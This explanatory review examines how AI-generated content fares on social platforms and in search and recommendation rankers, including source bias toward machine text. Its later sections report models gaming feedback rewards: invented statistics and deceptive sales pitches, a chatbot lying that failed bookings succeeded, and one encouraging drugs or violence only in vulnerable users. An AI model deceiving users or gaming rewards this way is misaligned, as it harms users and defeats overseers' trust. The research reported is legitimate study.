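### Why flagged posts are a biased sample

Both studies include only posts that somebody flagged as misleading, so they leave out most AI art, jokes and advertisements. Their results compare misleading AI posts with other misleading posts. Both also draw on the same platform's notes and use the same language model, Gemma 3, to help label posts, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

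Flagging can also make AI posts seem to get more views than other posts when they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 misleading AI posts and 1,000 other misleading posts. In each group, 900 posts get 1,000 views and 100 posts get 100,000 views, so the two groups have the same average. Volunteers flag all the popular posts in both groups. Among the unpopular posts, they flag 10% of the non-AI posts but only 5% of the AI posts, which are harder to recognise. The flagged non-AI posts then average about 53,000 views and the flagged AI posts about 69,000. A researcher comparing the flagged posts would find that AI posts get 30% more views, entirely because volunteers missed more of the unpopular AI posts.

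Something like this may happen on X. AI-generated posts took longer to get their first note, with a median of about 11.7 hours for images and 11.3 for videos, compared with 9.4 and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned posts. If volunteers are slower to notice AI posts, they may also miss more of them. On the other hand, 36% of flagged AI videos had a note that volunteers agreed on, compared with about 30% of other flagged videos. This could bring more unpopular AI videos into the sample used by Drolsbach and colleagues, which would make AI posts look less successful. The studies don't measure the size of either effect.

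### Machine-written comments on Reddit

*Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) reports a search for machine-written text on 51 Reddit forums between 2022 and 2024. The sample didn't depend on anyone flagging a comment, but the researchers studied only the long comments, about 9 million of the original 38 million, because software can't reliably classify short ones. They classified a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%. Machine-written text peaked at about 8.5% of comments in one forum in one month and was much rarer in most others. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimated share, so the true amount remains uncertain.

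The measure of engagement was a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes. Because forums differ, each comparison was between machine-written and human comments from the same forum and month, with at least 50 of each. Of the 102 comparisons, 76 showed no consistent difference. Machine-written comments did better in 25 and worse in one, a news forum in June 2023.

Of the 25 cases, ten came from a forum for relationship advice and seven from a forum for teenagers. Given the size of the difference in the relationship forum, a randomly chosen machine-written comment would beat a human one about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. The seven cases from the teenagers' forum came from a period that began in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers inspected some of that forum's early detections and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they think came from older software.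 At least some of these seven cases are therefore not evidence about modern AI writing.

Other factors could also explain these results. Machine-written comments were longer, averaging 419 words in discussion forums compared with 253 for human ones, so readers may have been voting for length or detail. La Cava and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match comments by topic or by the author's popularity. Timing may matter too, since early comments have longer to collect votes and a person using AI can write a long answer quickly.

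### When everyone gets an AI writing tool

A writing tool on Change.org, a petition website, allowed a stronger test. In October 2023, the site gave all users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafted a petition from a short description. Australian users got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2026), by Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, compares how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia during those weeks. The countries had followed similar trends before the launch, so the researchers attribute later differences to the tool.

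By one estimate, more than half of the petitions by people with access to an AI tool were AI-generated. The median petition became about 54 words longer, an increase of 49%, and its vocabulary became more varied and complex. The average similarity between petitions rose by 23%. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive.

But the petitions did no better. The share that got a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3), so the true effect could be a moderate fall or a small rise. The share with at least ten signatures did not improve either. Results were similar among people who wrote petitions both with and without access, so an influx of less committed writers can't explain the lack of improvement.

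Before the tool arrived, successful petitions tended to be longer and to have a more varied vocabulary. The tool gave petitions these features but did not make them more successful. Perhaps the features had been signs of a committed author, who would also have asked friends and neighbours to sign. A similar problem affects any study that finds a trait common among popular posts and concludes that adding it would make a post popular.

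Another possible explanation is that petitions compete for the same readers, so a tool that improves all of them gives none an advantage. A single AI-written petition among human ones might have done better, as AI posts did in the studies of X, even though giving everyone the tool had no effect on average. The study measures what happens when most writers can use AI, which is closer to the situation on large platforms, but it doesn't test whether AI helps one writer beat another.

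### Replies that do not mean quality

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned AI tools and asked people what they thought of the results. The researchers put 680 Americans into online discussion groups of five. Some groups had no AI help, while others had a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts or suggestions for starting a conversation. Each group discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each.

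All four tools made comments longer and led to more dislikes. The conversation starters also made comments significantly more likely to get a reply, but people in those groups rated the comments as less informative and lower in quality than people in the groups without AI did. A feed that ranked by replies would favour such comments, even though readers valued them less.

Participants in the AI groups thought that 38 to 44% of the others were using AI, while those in the groups without AI thought 14% were. Suspicion of AI use, as well as the text itself, could therefore have lowered some of the ratings. The groups were tiny and no algorithm ranked the comments, so the experiment can't show how far such comments would spread in a real feed.

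### Which traits help AI content spread

Drolsbach and colleagues measured several traits of misleading posts on X, and their figures can help check some common explanations for why AI content succeeds. The figures only show correlations and, as the petitions show, a trait that is correlated with success may not cause it.

Images and videos have the clearest connection with sharing. Posts with images got 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with videos got 46% more. But posts with images also got fewer impressions. About 87% of AI posts included media, compared with 70% of other posts.

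Emotion is a less convincing explanation. Negative posts got 26% more reposts and 12% more likes than neutral ones, but about 10% fewer impressions. AI posts were less often negative than the others (61% compared with 72%), so negativity can't explain why people reposted them more. AI posts were more often about entertainment (19% compared with 10%), and entertainment posts got more likes and impressions. The researchers measured the tone of the posts but not what readers felt.

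The language model rated 77% of the AI posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others, and posts rated hard to believe got more likes and impressions than those rated believable. But the researchers had told the model that every post was misleading, which may have led it to rate the posts as less believable than people scrolling past would.

Large followings can't explain the advantage either. Posts from accounts with more followers got more engagement, but accounts that posted AI content had fewer followers on average, about 596,000 compared with 882,000. Drolsbach and colleagues describe them as smaller accounts, but they are small only by comparison. A few very large accounts can raise an average a lot, so these averages are weak evidence of how much engagement an account with 200 followers could get.

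Publishing in volume gives producers more chances of a hit, and AI makes each attempt easier, but these studies don't show that AI posts succeed on X this way. Accounts with flagged AI posts had an average of only 1.4 of them in the data, compared with 2.4 for accounts with other flagged posts. Volume could still be an explanation, because the data leave out posts that nobody flagged. On Deezer, volume clearly increases supply, but most of the tracks have no listeners.

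None of these studies measured novelty, which people often cite as a reason AI content spreads. Drolsbach and colleagues leave novelty, emotional appeal and visual realism to future research. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of flagged AI images and videos rose around the release of popular new generators, but this could be just because more people were making them. If novelty matters, the advantage of AI images should shrink as people get used to each new style. The petition study gives some reason to expect this, since people's work becomes more alike when many of them use the same tool.

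## Tests of machine rankers that favour machine-written text

Flagged AI posts on X got more impressions than comparable human ones, but it isn't clear whether readers' likes caused this or resulted from it. The ranking model might also have favoured the AI posts before any reader responded. Researchers have tested this possibility mainly with search models, which have to rank a text by its content alone. They use the term "source bias" for a ranking model's tendency to place AI-written text above human-written text with the same meaning.

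### Two versions of the same passage

A neural retriever is a search model that matches queries with relevant documents by comparing lists of numbers, called vectors, much as Instagram's shortlisting model matches readers with posts. To score a document, the model multiplies each number in the query's vector by the matching number in the document's vector and adds up the results. Suppose each vector has only two numbers: (0.8, 0.6) for the query, (0.6, 0.6) for a human passage and (0.7, 0.6) for a machine's rewrite of that passage. The human passage scores 0.84 and the rewrite 0.92, so the rewrite ranks first although it says the same thing. This can happen because the numbers reflect a text's style as well as its subject.

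*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test for source bias. The researchers had the language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, using only the prompt "Please rewrite the following text". They mixed the rewrites with the originals and ran existing test queries on the combined collection. They and their colleagues also compared 50 pairs from each set of texts without knowing which version was which, and judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in at least 98% of cases.

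The table shows how often each model ranked a relevant abstract first for the 300 science queries. For the remaining queries, an irrelevant abstract came first. The last column shows what share of the relevant abstracts ranked first were machine versions, so 50% would mean no bias.

| Ranking model | Type | Human version first | Machine version first | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword | 26.7% | 21.0% | 44% |
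| Contriever | Neural | 24.0% | 31.0% | 56% |
| TAS-B | Neural | 20.0% | 31.7% | 61% |
| ANCE | Neural | 15.3% | 24.7% | 62% |
| monoT5 | Neural, re-ranks BM25's top 100 | 19.7% | 39.7% | 67% |

Dai and colleagues express the gap for ANCE as −47%, the difference between its two figures divided by their average. When they scored the top five results instead of only the first, the gap shrank to −14%. The bias therefore seems to mainly affect which of two closely ranked versions comes first.

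These results suggested that neural search favours machine-written text and keyword search favours human-written text, but later tests have found exceptions to both patterns.

### Keyword search and the wording of the query

BM25 and similar methods score a document by the query words it contains, and give more credit for rare words. They do not learn anything about style, so a preference for human-written text is surprising. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, traced the preference to the queries. People wrote the test queries, using words that also appear in other people's documents. A language model tends to replace "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", so its rewrite can lose words that match the query.

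To check this, they tested four keyword methods on eight collections, first with human queries and then with GPT-4's rewrites of those queries. They measured preference on a scale from −1 (only machine text favoured) to +1 (only human text favoured). With human queries, all 32 combinations of method and collection favoured human text. With GPT-4's queries, every combination favoured human text less, and half favoured machine text, though often only slightly. BM25's score fell from +0.35 to +0.19 on a collection of web searches and from +0.12 to −0.02 on a collection of multi-step questions.

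Huang and colleagues also found that the preference correlated strongly (0.93 to 0.96) with how similar the query's word frequencies were to those of each set of documents. Keyword search could therefore stop favouring human authors as AI assistants write more of the queries, even if nobody changes the ranking formula.

### The perplexity explanation

One explanation for the bias in neural retrievers is that machine text is easier to predict. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

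perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the words)

Perplexity is 4 if the model gives each word a probability of one in four, and 50 if it gives each word one in fifty. Generators tend to pick likely words, so their output usually has low perplexity. Many retrievers are built on models such as BERT, which developers first train to fill in missing words, so these retrievers might give higher scores to text whose words are easy to fill in.

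Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, tested this by having Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at several temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a generator picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and ANCE gave it higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. But the plotted values are averages, which hide most of the variation between individual passages.

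A two-stage regression also estimated the effect of perplexity itself on a document's score. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the second predicts the document's score from that predicted perplexity. The estimated effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of model and collection.

This method has a serious weakness because it assumes that machine authorship affects the score only through perplexity, which is the question in dispute. The first stage uses only whether a human or a machine wrote the text, so the estimate is the difference in score between machine and human versions divided by their difference in perplexity. If the machine versions score 0.6 points higher and their perplexity is 2 points lower, the estimated effect is −0.3 points of score per point of perplexity. The estimate would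 be the same if the higher score came entirely from vocabulary or length.

### How training changes the bias

All the neural retrievers in the original study had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries paired with passages marked as relevant. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) therefore tested four models before and after this training, using the same two collections as Dai and colleagues. The table gives the share of correct first places held by machine versions, calculated from the 2026 results.

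| Model | Abstracts, before | Abstracts, after | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 45% | 56% | 45% | 56% |
| E5 | 79% | 60% | 37% | 54% |
| AugTriever, version 1 | 53% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| AugTriever, version 2 | 48% | 68% | 73% | 51% |

Before training on MS MARCO, the models had no common preference. E5, for example, strongly favoured machine text among the abstracts and human text on Wikipedia. After training, seven of the eight results favoured machine text. Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently moves rankings towards machine text, but their figures moved that way in only five of the eight cases. Some results are also fragile. After training, the first AugTriever model ranked a relevant abstract first for only about 29 of the 300 queries, so its 69% for machine text is based on 20 machine versions and 9 human ones.

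The choice of training text can reverse the bias. After Contriever was trained on human-written Wikipedia passages, machine-written versions made up 26% of the correct passages it ranked first in tests on Wikipedia. After it was trained on machine rewrites of those passages, the share was 62%.

Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs. They used each retriever's own internal representation to calculate perplexity, then counted how often the version with lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the bias, this should have happened well over half the time. It happened close to 50% of the time, and 42% of the time for Contriever on the abstracts. This is evidence against the perplexity explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the researchers had to calculate perplexity by attaching BERT's original word-prediction component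 to a model that had since changed. A poor fit between the two could also push agreement towards chance.

### Surface shortcuts in relevance labels

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), by Huang, Bi and colleagues, offers a reason why training on relevance labels would have this effect. A retriever learns by comparing passages marked as relevant with other passages. In MS MARCO, the relevant passages tend to be more predictable and to use slightly more specific words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A model that learns to treat predictable, specific wording as a sign of relevance will therefore favour machine text, even if it never saw any during training.

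Researchers tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections and measured the shares of human and machine text in the top five results, giving more weight to higher places. The five models trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every collection, though not always significantly. The machine share ranged from just over 50% to 67%. General-purpose models and models trained without relevance labels gave mixed results. SimCSE, which was trained without them, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 collections. When the researchers trained three such models on MS MARCO, the results moved towards machine text in 34 of 42 cases. The machine passages were shorter, but lengthening them did not remove the bias, so length can't explain it.

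The researchers then varied the passages that the model learned to reject. When these were relevant to other queries, the prose on both sides of the comparison was similar, and the machine share averaged 51%. When they came from the wider collection and merely resembled good answers, the share was about 55%. This difference is the most direct evidence for the shortcut explanation, but using passages relevant to other queries also made the training task easier and produced a less accurate search model. Huang and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate these effects and describe relevance labels as a plausible contributor rather than the only cause.

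The researchers also reduced the bias without retraining the models. They calculated the average difference between the vectors of machine-written and human-written text, then removed each document vector's component along that difference. In the two-number example, the versions differ only in their first number, so setting it to zero gives both a score of 0.36. On real collections, the correction left between 10% and 67% of the original bias, depending on the model.

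Developers can overcorrect, however. Dai and colleagues added a training penalty that applied whenever a machine rewrite scored above its original. At the strongest setting, the machine-written share of the ranker ANCE's correct top results fell from 62% to about 16%, which would put people who edit their writing with AI at a disadvantage.

The perplexity and shortcut explanations overlap, because predictability is one of the shortcuts that Huang and colleagues describe. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, they found a correlation of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and relevance scores. A weak correlation is expected when most documents are about different subjects, and perplexity might still affect how two versions of the same passage are scored. But the reversals are hard to explain by perplexity alone. The rewrites were the same before and after training, so something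 the models learned must have changed how they scored them.

### Language models choosing between descriptions

A developer can also use a language model as the ranker by giving it several texts and asking it to choose. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model (*AI–AI bias*, PNAS). The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the item with GPT-4's description.

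| Item | Research assistants | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The assistants' choices matter because a model might pick GPT-4's text for being better written. The assistants also chose it more than half the time for papers and films, so quality may explain part of the models' preference there. For products, they preferred the human descriptions, and the 53-percentage-point gap is much harder to explain by quality. But only six assistants judged each type of item, and they weren't real customers. For films, the gap disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries.

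The order of the two texts affected many choices. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, which keeps a habit of picking the first text from favouring either source, but the habit can still hide a real preference. If a model picks the first text regardless of its source in 80% of decisions and picks the machine text in 90% of the rest, it will pick machine text 58% of the time overall.

The models don't seem to favour their own writing over other models' writing. Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the same data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, comparing how often models chose their own text with how often they chose text by other models. For products, the rates were 78.8% and 77.5%. Across all three types of item, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models may slightly prefer their own text, but this preference would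 be much smaller than their general preference for machine text. A seller who used one popular model to write a description could expect the others to favour it too.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the results may not show that models recognise AI authorship, because nobody told the models who had written each description. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* describes tests in which models answered questions from documents labelled by author. The models could show a bias towards crediting documents labelled as human-written. A model might therefore favour machine prose when there are no labels, but favour human authors when documents are labelled.

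### Language models as recommenders

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested language models on social media posts, which are very different from product descriptions. They took 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter users, repeatedly gave sets of 100 to GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked for the best ten. Newer models have since replaced all three.

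When a neutral prompt asked the models for a ranking, the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they chose than among those they passed over. Because the models chose a tenth of each pool, the share among the chosen posts was about 25 points higher than in the pool as a whole. The models also tended to choose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. They had no data on likes or clicks in this test, so these preferences came from the text alone.

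When the researchers asked for controversial posts, topic explained about 11% of the variation in which posts the models chose, compared with 1% when they asked for popular ones. The models also strongly favoured older authors when asked for controversial posts, but slightly disfavoured them when asked for popular ones.

Adding like and repost counts to the prompt made the models favour posts that were already popular. The chosen posts averaged 2.8 likes when the models were given only text and 7.8 when they were also given the counts. A platform that replaces its engagement formula with a language model may therefore still select for engagement if it includes those counts in the prompt.

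Pagan and colleagues did not compare AI-written posts with human ones, so their results don't show source bias. But they suggest that AI posts could benefit indirectly, because if a language model favours long, opinionated posts about the news, anyone can use AI to produce them in bulk. The experiment also had no personalisation. A recommender with access to a reader's history might choose fewer news posts for someone who never reads them.

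### Separating the ranker's preference from the readers'

Source bias and selection for engagement can produce the same engagement figures. Suppose a ranker shows a machine-written post to 600 people and a human version to 400, and 5% of each audience likes what it sees. The machine version gets 30 likes and the human version 20, although readers liked both equally. Comparing likes per view would show that the difference came from exposure, if the two audiences were similar. Showing each version to a random group of readers would make the audiences similar.

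The findings about search models also may not apply to social feeds. A search model learns from judgements of relevance, whereas Instagram's shortlisting model learns from likes and similar reactions. Even X's Phoenix, which is built like a language model, predicts what readers will do. Such a model could learn to favour or avoid machine-written text, depending on whether readers engaged with it more or scrolled past. A platform could check this by running the rewrite test on its own ranker with new posts that have no reactions yet.

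Neither effect is evidence of what readers value. In the original rewrite test, the human judges usually found the two versions equal in both quality and relevance, so a reader who got the machine version would have lost little, though the human author would have lost a visit. The reader would lose more if the rewrite had introduced an error that the ranker couldn't detect.

### When favoured text becomes training data

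A small bias could grow if the ranker's choices influence its later training. Machine text that ranks higher gets more clicks, and developers may treat those clicks as signs of relevance. The next ranker would then learn from a larger share of machine text. Language models that train on popular web pages could also end up training on more machine text.

Xion and Nejdl tested one step of this loop by training retrievers on machine rewrites, and most of the retrievers then favoured machine text. Their paper and one by Huang and colleagues both warn about the full loop, but all their evidence comes from the laboratory, not from a live service.

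The laboratory results also suggest that the loop need not end with machine text in every first place. On Wikipedia, the machine-written share of the correct passages that Contriever ranked first rose from 26% to 62% when its training passages went from all human to all machine. If the share rises steadily between those points, and each new ranker trains on the mix of passages that the previous one ranked first, the machine share would settle at about 41%. The same calculation for the scientific abstracts gives about 60%. Both calculations assume that every passage exists in one human and one machine version. On a real platform, publishers who saw machine text ranking well could produce more of it, which would raise its share even if the ranker's bias stayed the same.

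## Experiments that train models to win an audience

A ranking system can only choose among existing posts, but a developer can also use the audience's reactions to retrain the model that writes the posts. Human creators also adapt to what ranks well, but a model can write thousands of versions in an hour, and training can pick up differences too small for a person to notice.

### Choosing posts and changing the writer

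*Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes a system that only chose among finished subject lines for a social network's emails. Users had 6.5% fewer sessions on the site when ChatGPT wrote "engaging" subject lines than when a simple rule produced them, and 2.8% fewer when ChatGPT took the wording from the post itself. Adding a second model, trained on users' reactions, to judge the lines turned the 2.8% loss into a 1% gain. ChatGPT itself never changed, so the range of lines it could write stayed the same.

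Retraining changes that range. Suppose a model puts an invented statistic in 1% of its posts, and such a post beats one without a statistic 55% of the time. A system that shows the better of two random posts will show an invented statistic about 1.1% of the time, however long it runs. If the developer instead trains the model to imitate the winners, and repeats this with each new version, more than half of the model's posts will contain an invented statistic after about 50 rounds.

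Training can find content that no human producer had tried, because each round starts from the last round's winners and small changes add up. Nobody has to think of the result in advance or find it sensible. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a deliberately silly test in which the reward rose whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Within 100 training steps, the models were exploiting this almost as much as they could. But training can only reward what a model happens to write, and developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

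### Moloch's Bargain

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for an audience on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to be persuasive but faithful to the source. For social media, the aim was to get the most likes.

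The model wrote two versions for each source text. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then commented on both and picked one to buy, vote for or like. The characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, came from a set of short biographies.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character said about the two versions:

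loss = −log P(winning version) − Σ log P(each character's comments)

Training lowers this number by making the winning versions and the comments more probable. El and Zou expected the comments to help because a comment can show which part of a pitch worked, while a vote applies to the whole pitch.

A larger model, GPT-4o, scored misbehaviour by answering a yes-or-no question about each text. A sales pitch counted as misrepresentation if it involved conduct likely to be unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. A speech counted as populist if it used charged phrases such as "take back". "Disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. For example, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, but a trained model's post gave 80.

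### From percentages to posts

In the result that has drawn the most attention, Qwen trained with text feedback gained 7.5% in engagement while its disinformation rose by 188.6%. The engagement figure means that the simulated audience preferred the trained model's post to the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, instead of 50%. The total number of likes was fixed, because every character had to like one of the two posts. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

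The table gives the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged.

| Task and behaviour | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
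| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Some of the other headline percentages describe very few texts. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing and the 16.3% rise in encouragement of unsafe behaviour each amount to about three more texts in 1,024. The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with the 14.0% rise in deception, but the sales gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, a run in which deception rose by 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with increases in misbehaviour from Qwen, which gained only 2.4%. The social media figures all come from one run.

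Two combinations of task and model don't fit the pattern. After training, Llama's social media posts won more likes but contained fewer invented numbers. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won at most 50.5% of comparisons, so the deception brought almost no advantage.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with a simulated audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. On average, populist speeches and misleading pitches again became more common, by 19% and 18%, but disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Across both audiences, all eight versions trained for social media won more likes than the untrained model, but only three invented numbers more often, while the other five did so less often.

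Even the 188.6% rise depends heavily on its starting point. Qwen with text feedback ended at 4.79% with both audiences, but the untrained model scored 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, so the same final rate was a rise of 189% in the first and 77% in the second. The untrained model should have written the same way for both audiences, since it had received no feedback from either. The paper's margins of error come from running the judge three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

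### Whether the lies won the likes

The figures also suggest that inventing numbers was mostly a side effect. Even if every flagged post by the trained Qwen model had won its comparison, instead of the half expected by chance, those wins would explain at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points the model gained. The rest must have come from posts without invented numbers, so a developer might be able to remove the invented numbers and keep most of the gain.

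*Evolving Deception* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that deception is what makes models win. In its bidding games, explicit permission to deceive raised the density of GPT-5's deception from 0.64 to 0.78 on the paper's scale but didn't improve its success. One group of strong bidders won 66% of the time with permission and 80% when the instructions didn't mention deception. However, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception in a study of bargaining agents that included fine-tuning for financial gain. Both studies used simulations, and their designs differed from that of El and Zou's experiment. As of October 2026, no other team appears to have directly replicated that experiment.

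### What El and Zou checked with people

People checked the labels given by the judge, GPT-4o, on 100 texts, ten positive and ten negative for each of the five behaviours. They agreed with 18 of the 20 labels for social media disinformation and 16 of the 20 for unsafe encouragement. But a check this small can't measure rare errors. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of posts, that would be about ten posts in 1,024, more than half of the 17 it flagged for untrained Qwen. A check of ten negative posts would probably find none of these errors.

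El and Zou also tested whether people agreed with the simulated shoppers. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, and people chose the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. The human result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats the 925 choices as independent although 19 people judged each pair. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the choices were independent, but 14 points if everyone agreed about each pair, since there would then effectively be only 49 observations.

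This test supports the claim that training on a simulated audience can produce pitches that real people prefer. It provides little evidence about whether people reward deception, because if the judge's rate of 2.6% held, about one of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been misleading. El and Zou didn't test the speeches or the social media posts on people.

A simulated audience may also have weaknesses that people don't share. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained with a small language model as judge learned to write very long replies, repeat what had just been said and ask needless questions. All these tricks worked less well on a stronger judge. One model played all 20 characters in *Moloch's Bargain*, so a post written in a style that model tended to favor could win over most of them at once.

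Real readers can scroll past both posts, look up the death toll or write a correction. El and Zou accept that people who know the facts may react badly to made-up claims. But a real platform could also make the problem worse, since a company can retrain its model every week for years, whereas this experiment had a single round of training. The experiment also didn't test the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn about, in which rivals respond to each other's tactics, because each model competed only with its own drafts during training.

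### Training on real reactions

Meta has trained a text generator on how real people respond to advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a large test in which advertisers with the new model got significantly higher click-through rates and created about three more variations of their ads on average. This test is closer to the conditions of a social feed than a test with a simulated audience, but a click doesn't show whether an ad was accurate.

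Scott and Roberts (2026) studied accuracy in *KARMA* using real votes from Reddit. They trained a small model to predict whether a comment would score at least 40% as highly as the comment it answered. Its predictions were right 71% of the time. They then used these predictions as the reward for training six other models. They trained some versions on ordinary chats, with no Reddit text, and others on Reddit conversations.

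All six models trained on ordinary chats did worse afterwards on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Scott and Roberts conclude that the votes themselves favour inaccuracy. They say that truthfulness fell in every condition, but in their own results three of the six models trained on Reddit conversations did better than before. They also had no comparison group trained in the same way with an unrelated reward, so the training process may have caused some of the decline. Five of the six models trained on ordinary chats became less toxic, so the votes did not simply reward hostility.

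Companies have also trained chatbots on their users' reactions. Only one person reads a chatbot's reply and no feed ranks it, but the reward is the same kind of quick behavioural signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can add to replies from Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but this correlation doesn't prove that earning hearts brings people back.

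They combined a reward for predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and tested two versions on live users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

If the ordinary rate was one heart per 1,000 replies, a 28% increase brings it to about 1.3. The replies became more bubbly, while the models' scores for helpfulness and safety fell. People rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward also discouraged appropriate refusals. When the researchers optimized too hard for hearts, the model began saying goodbye early, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give a heart when they end a conversation.

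Meta relied less on user reactions when it trained chatbots with user-made personalities. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, the last eight of which Meta tested on live users for seven days each. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which reply was more engaging, because user reactions were too noisy. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select training examples.

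The stated goal was engagement, but the chatbots' instruction following also improved from 59.2% to 84.8%, so training for engagement doesn't necessarily make a model worse in every other way. A seven-day test is too short to show whether people kept using the chatbots for months or were glad to have used them that long.

### Users who reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines how an average across all users can hide what happens to a few of them. The research was done before companies had published much about training models on user feedback. The chatbot in the study talked to simulated users, who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made the approved kinds of answer more likely, and the cycle repeated. The chatbot started as a safety-trained version of Llama 3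 and behaved well in nearly all the situations tested.

Within a few rounds, the model was giving users harmful answers that they approved of. When a flight booking failed, for example, it said the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users to take drugs or be violent if they wanted to.

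These users were built to reward such answers, so the researchers also tried a mixture in which only 2% would do so. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise the rest properly, because treating the groups differently wins the most approval. If vulnerable users approve only of harmful answers and everyone else approves only of good ones, giving everyone good answers pleases 98% of users, while giving each group the answers it prefers pleases them all. A feed can also treat vulnerable people differently, but it needs a suitable post to show them, whereas a chatbot can write a suitable answer on the spot.

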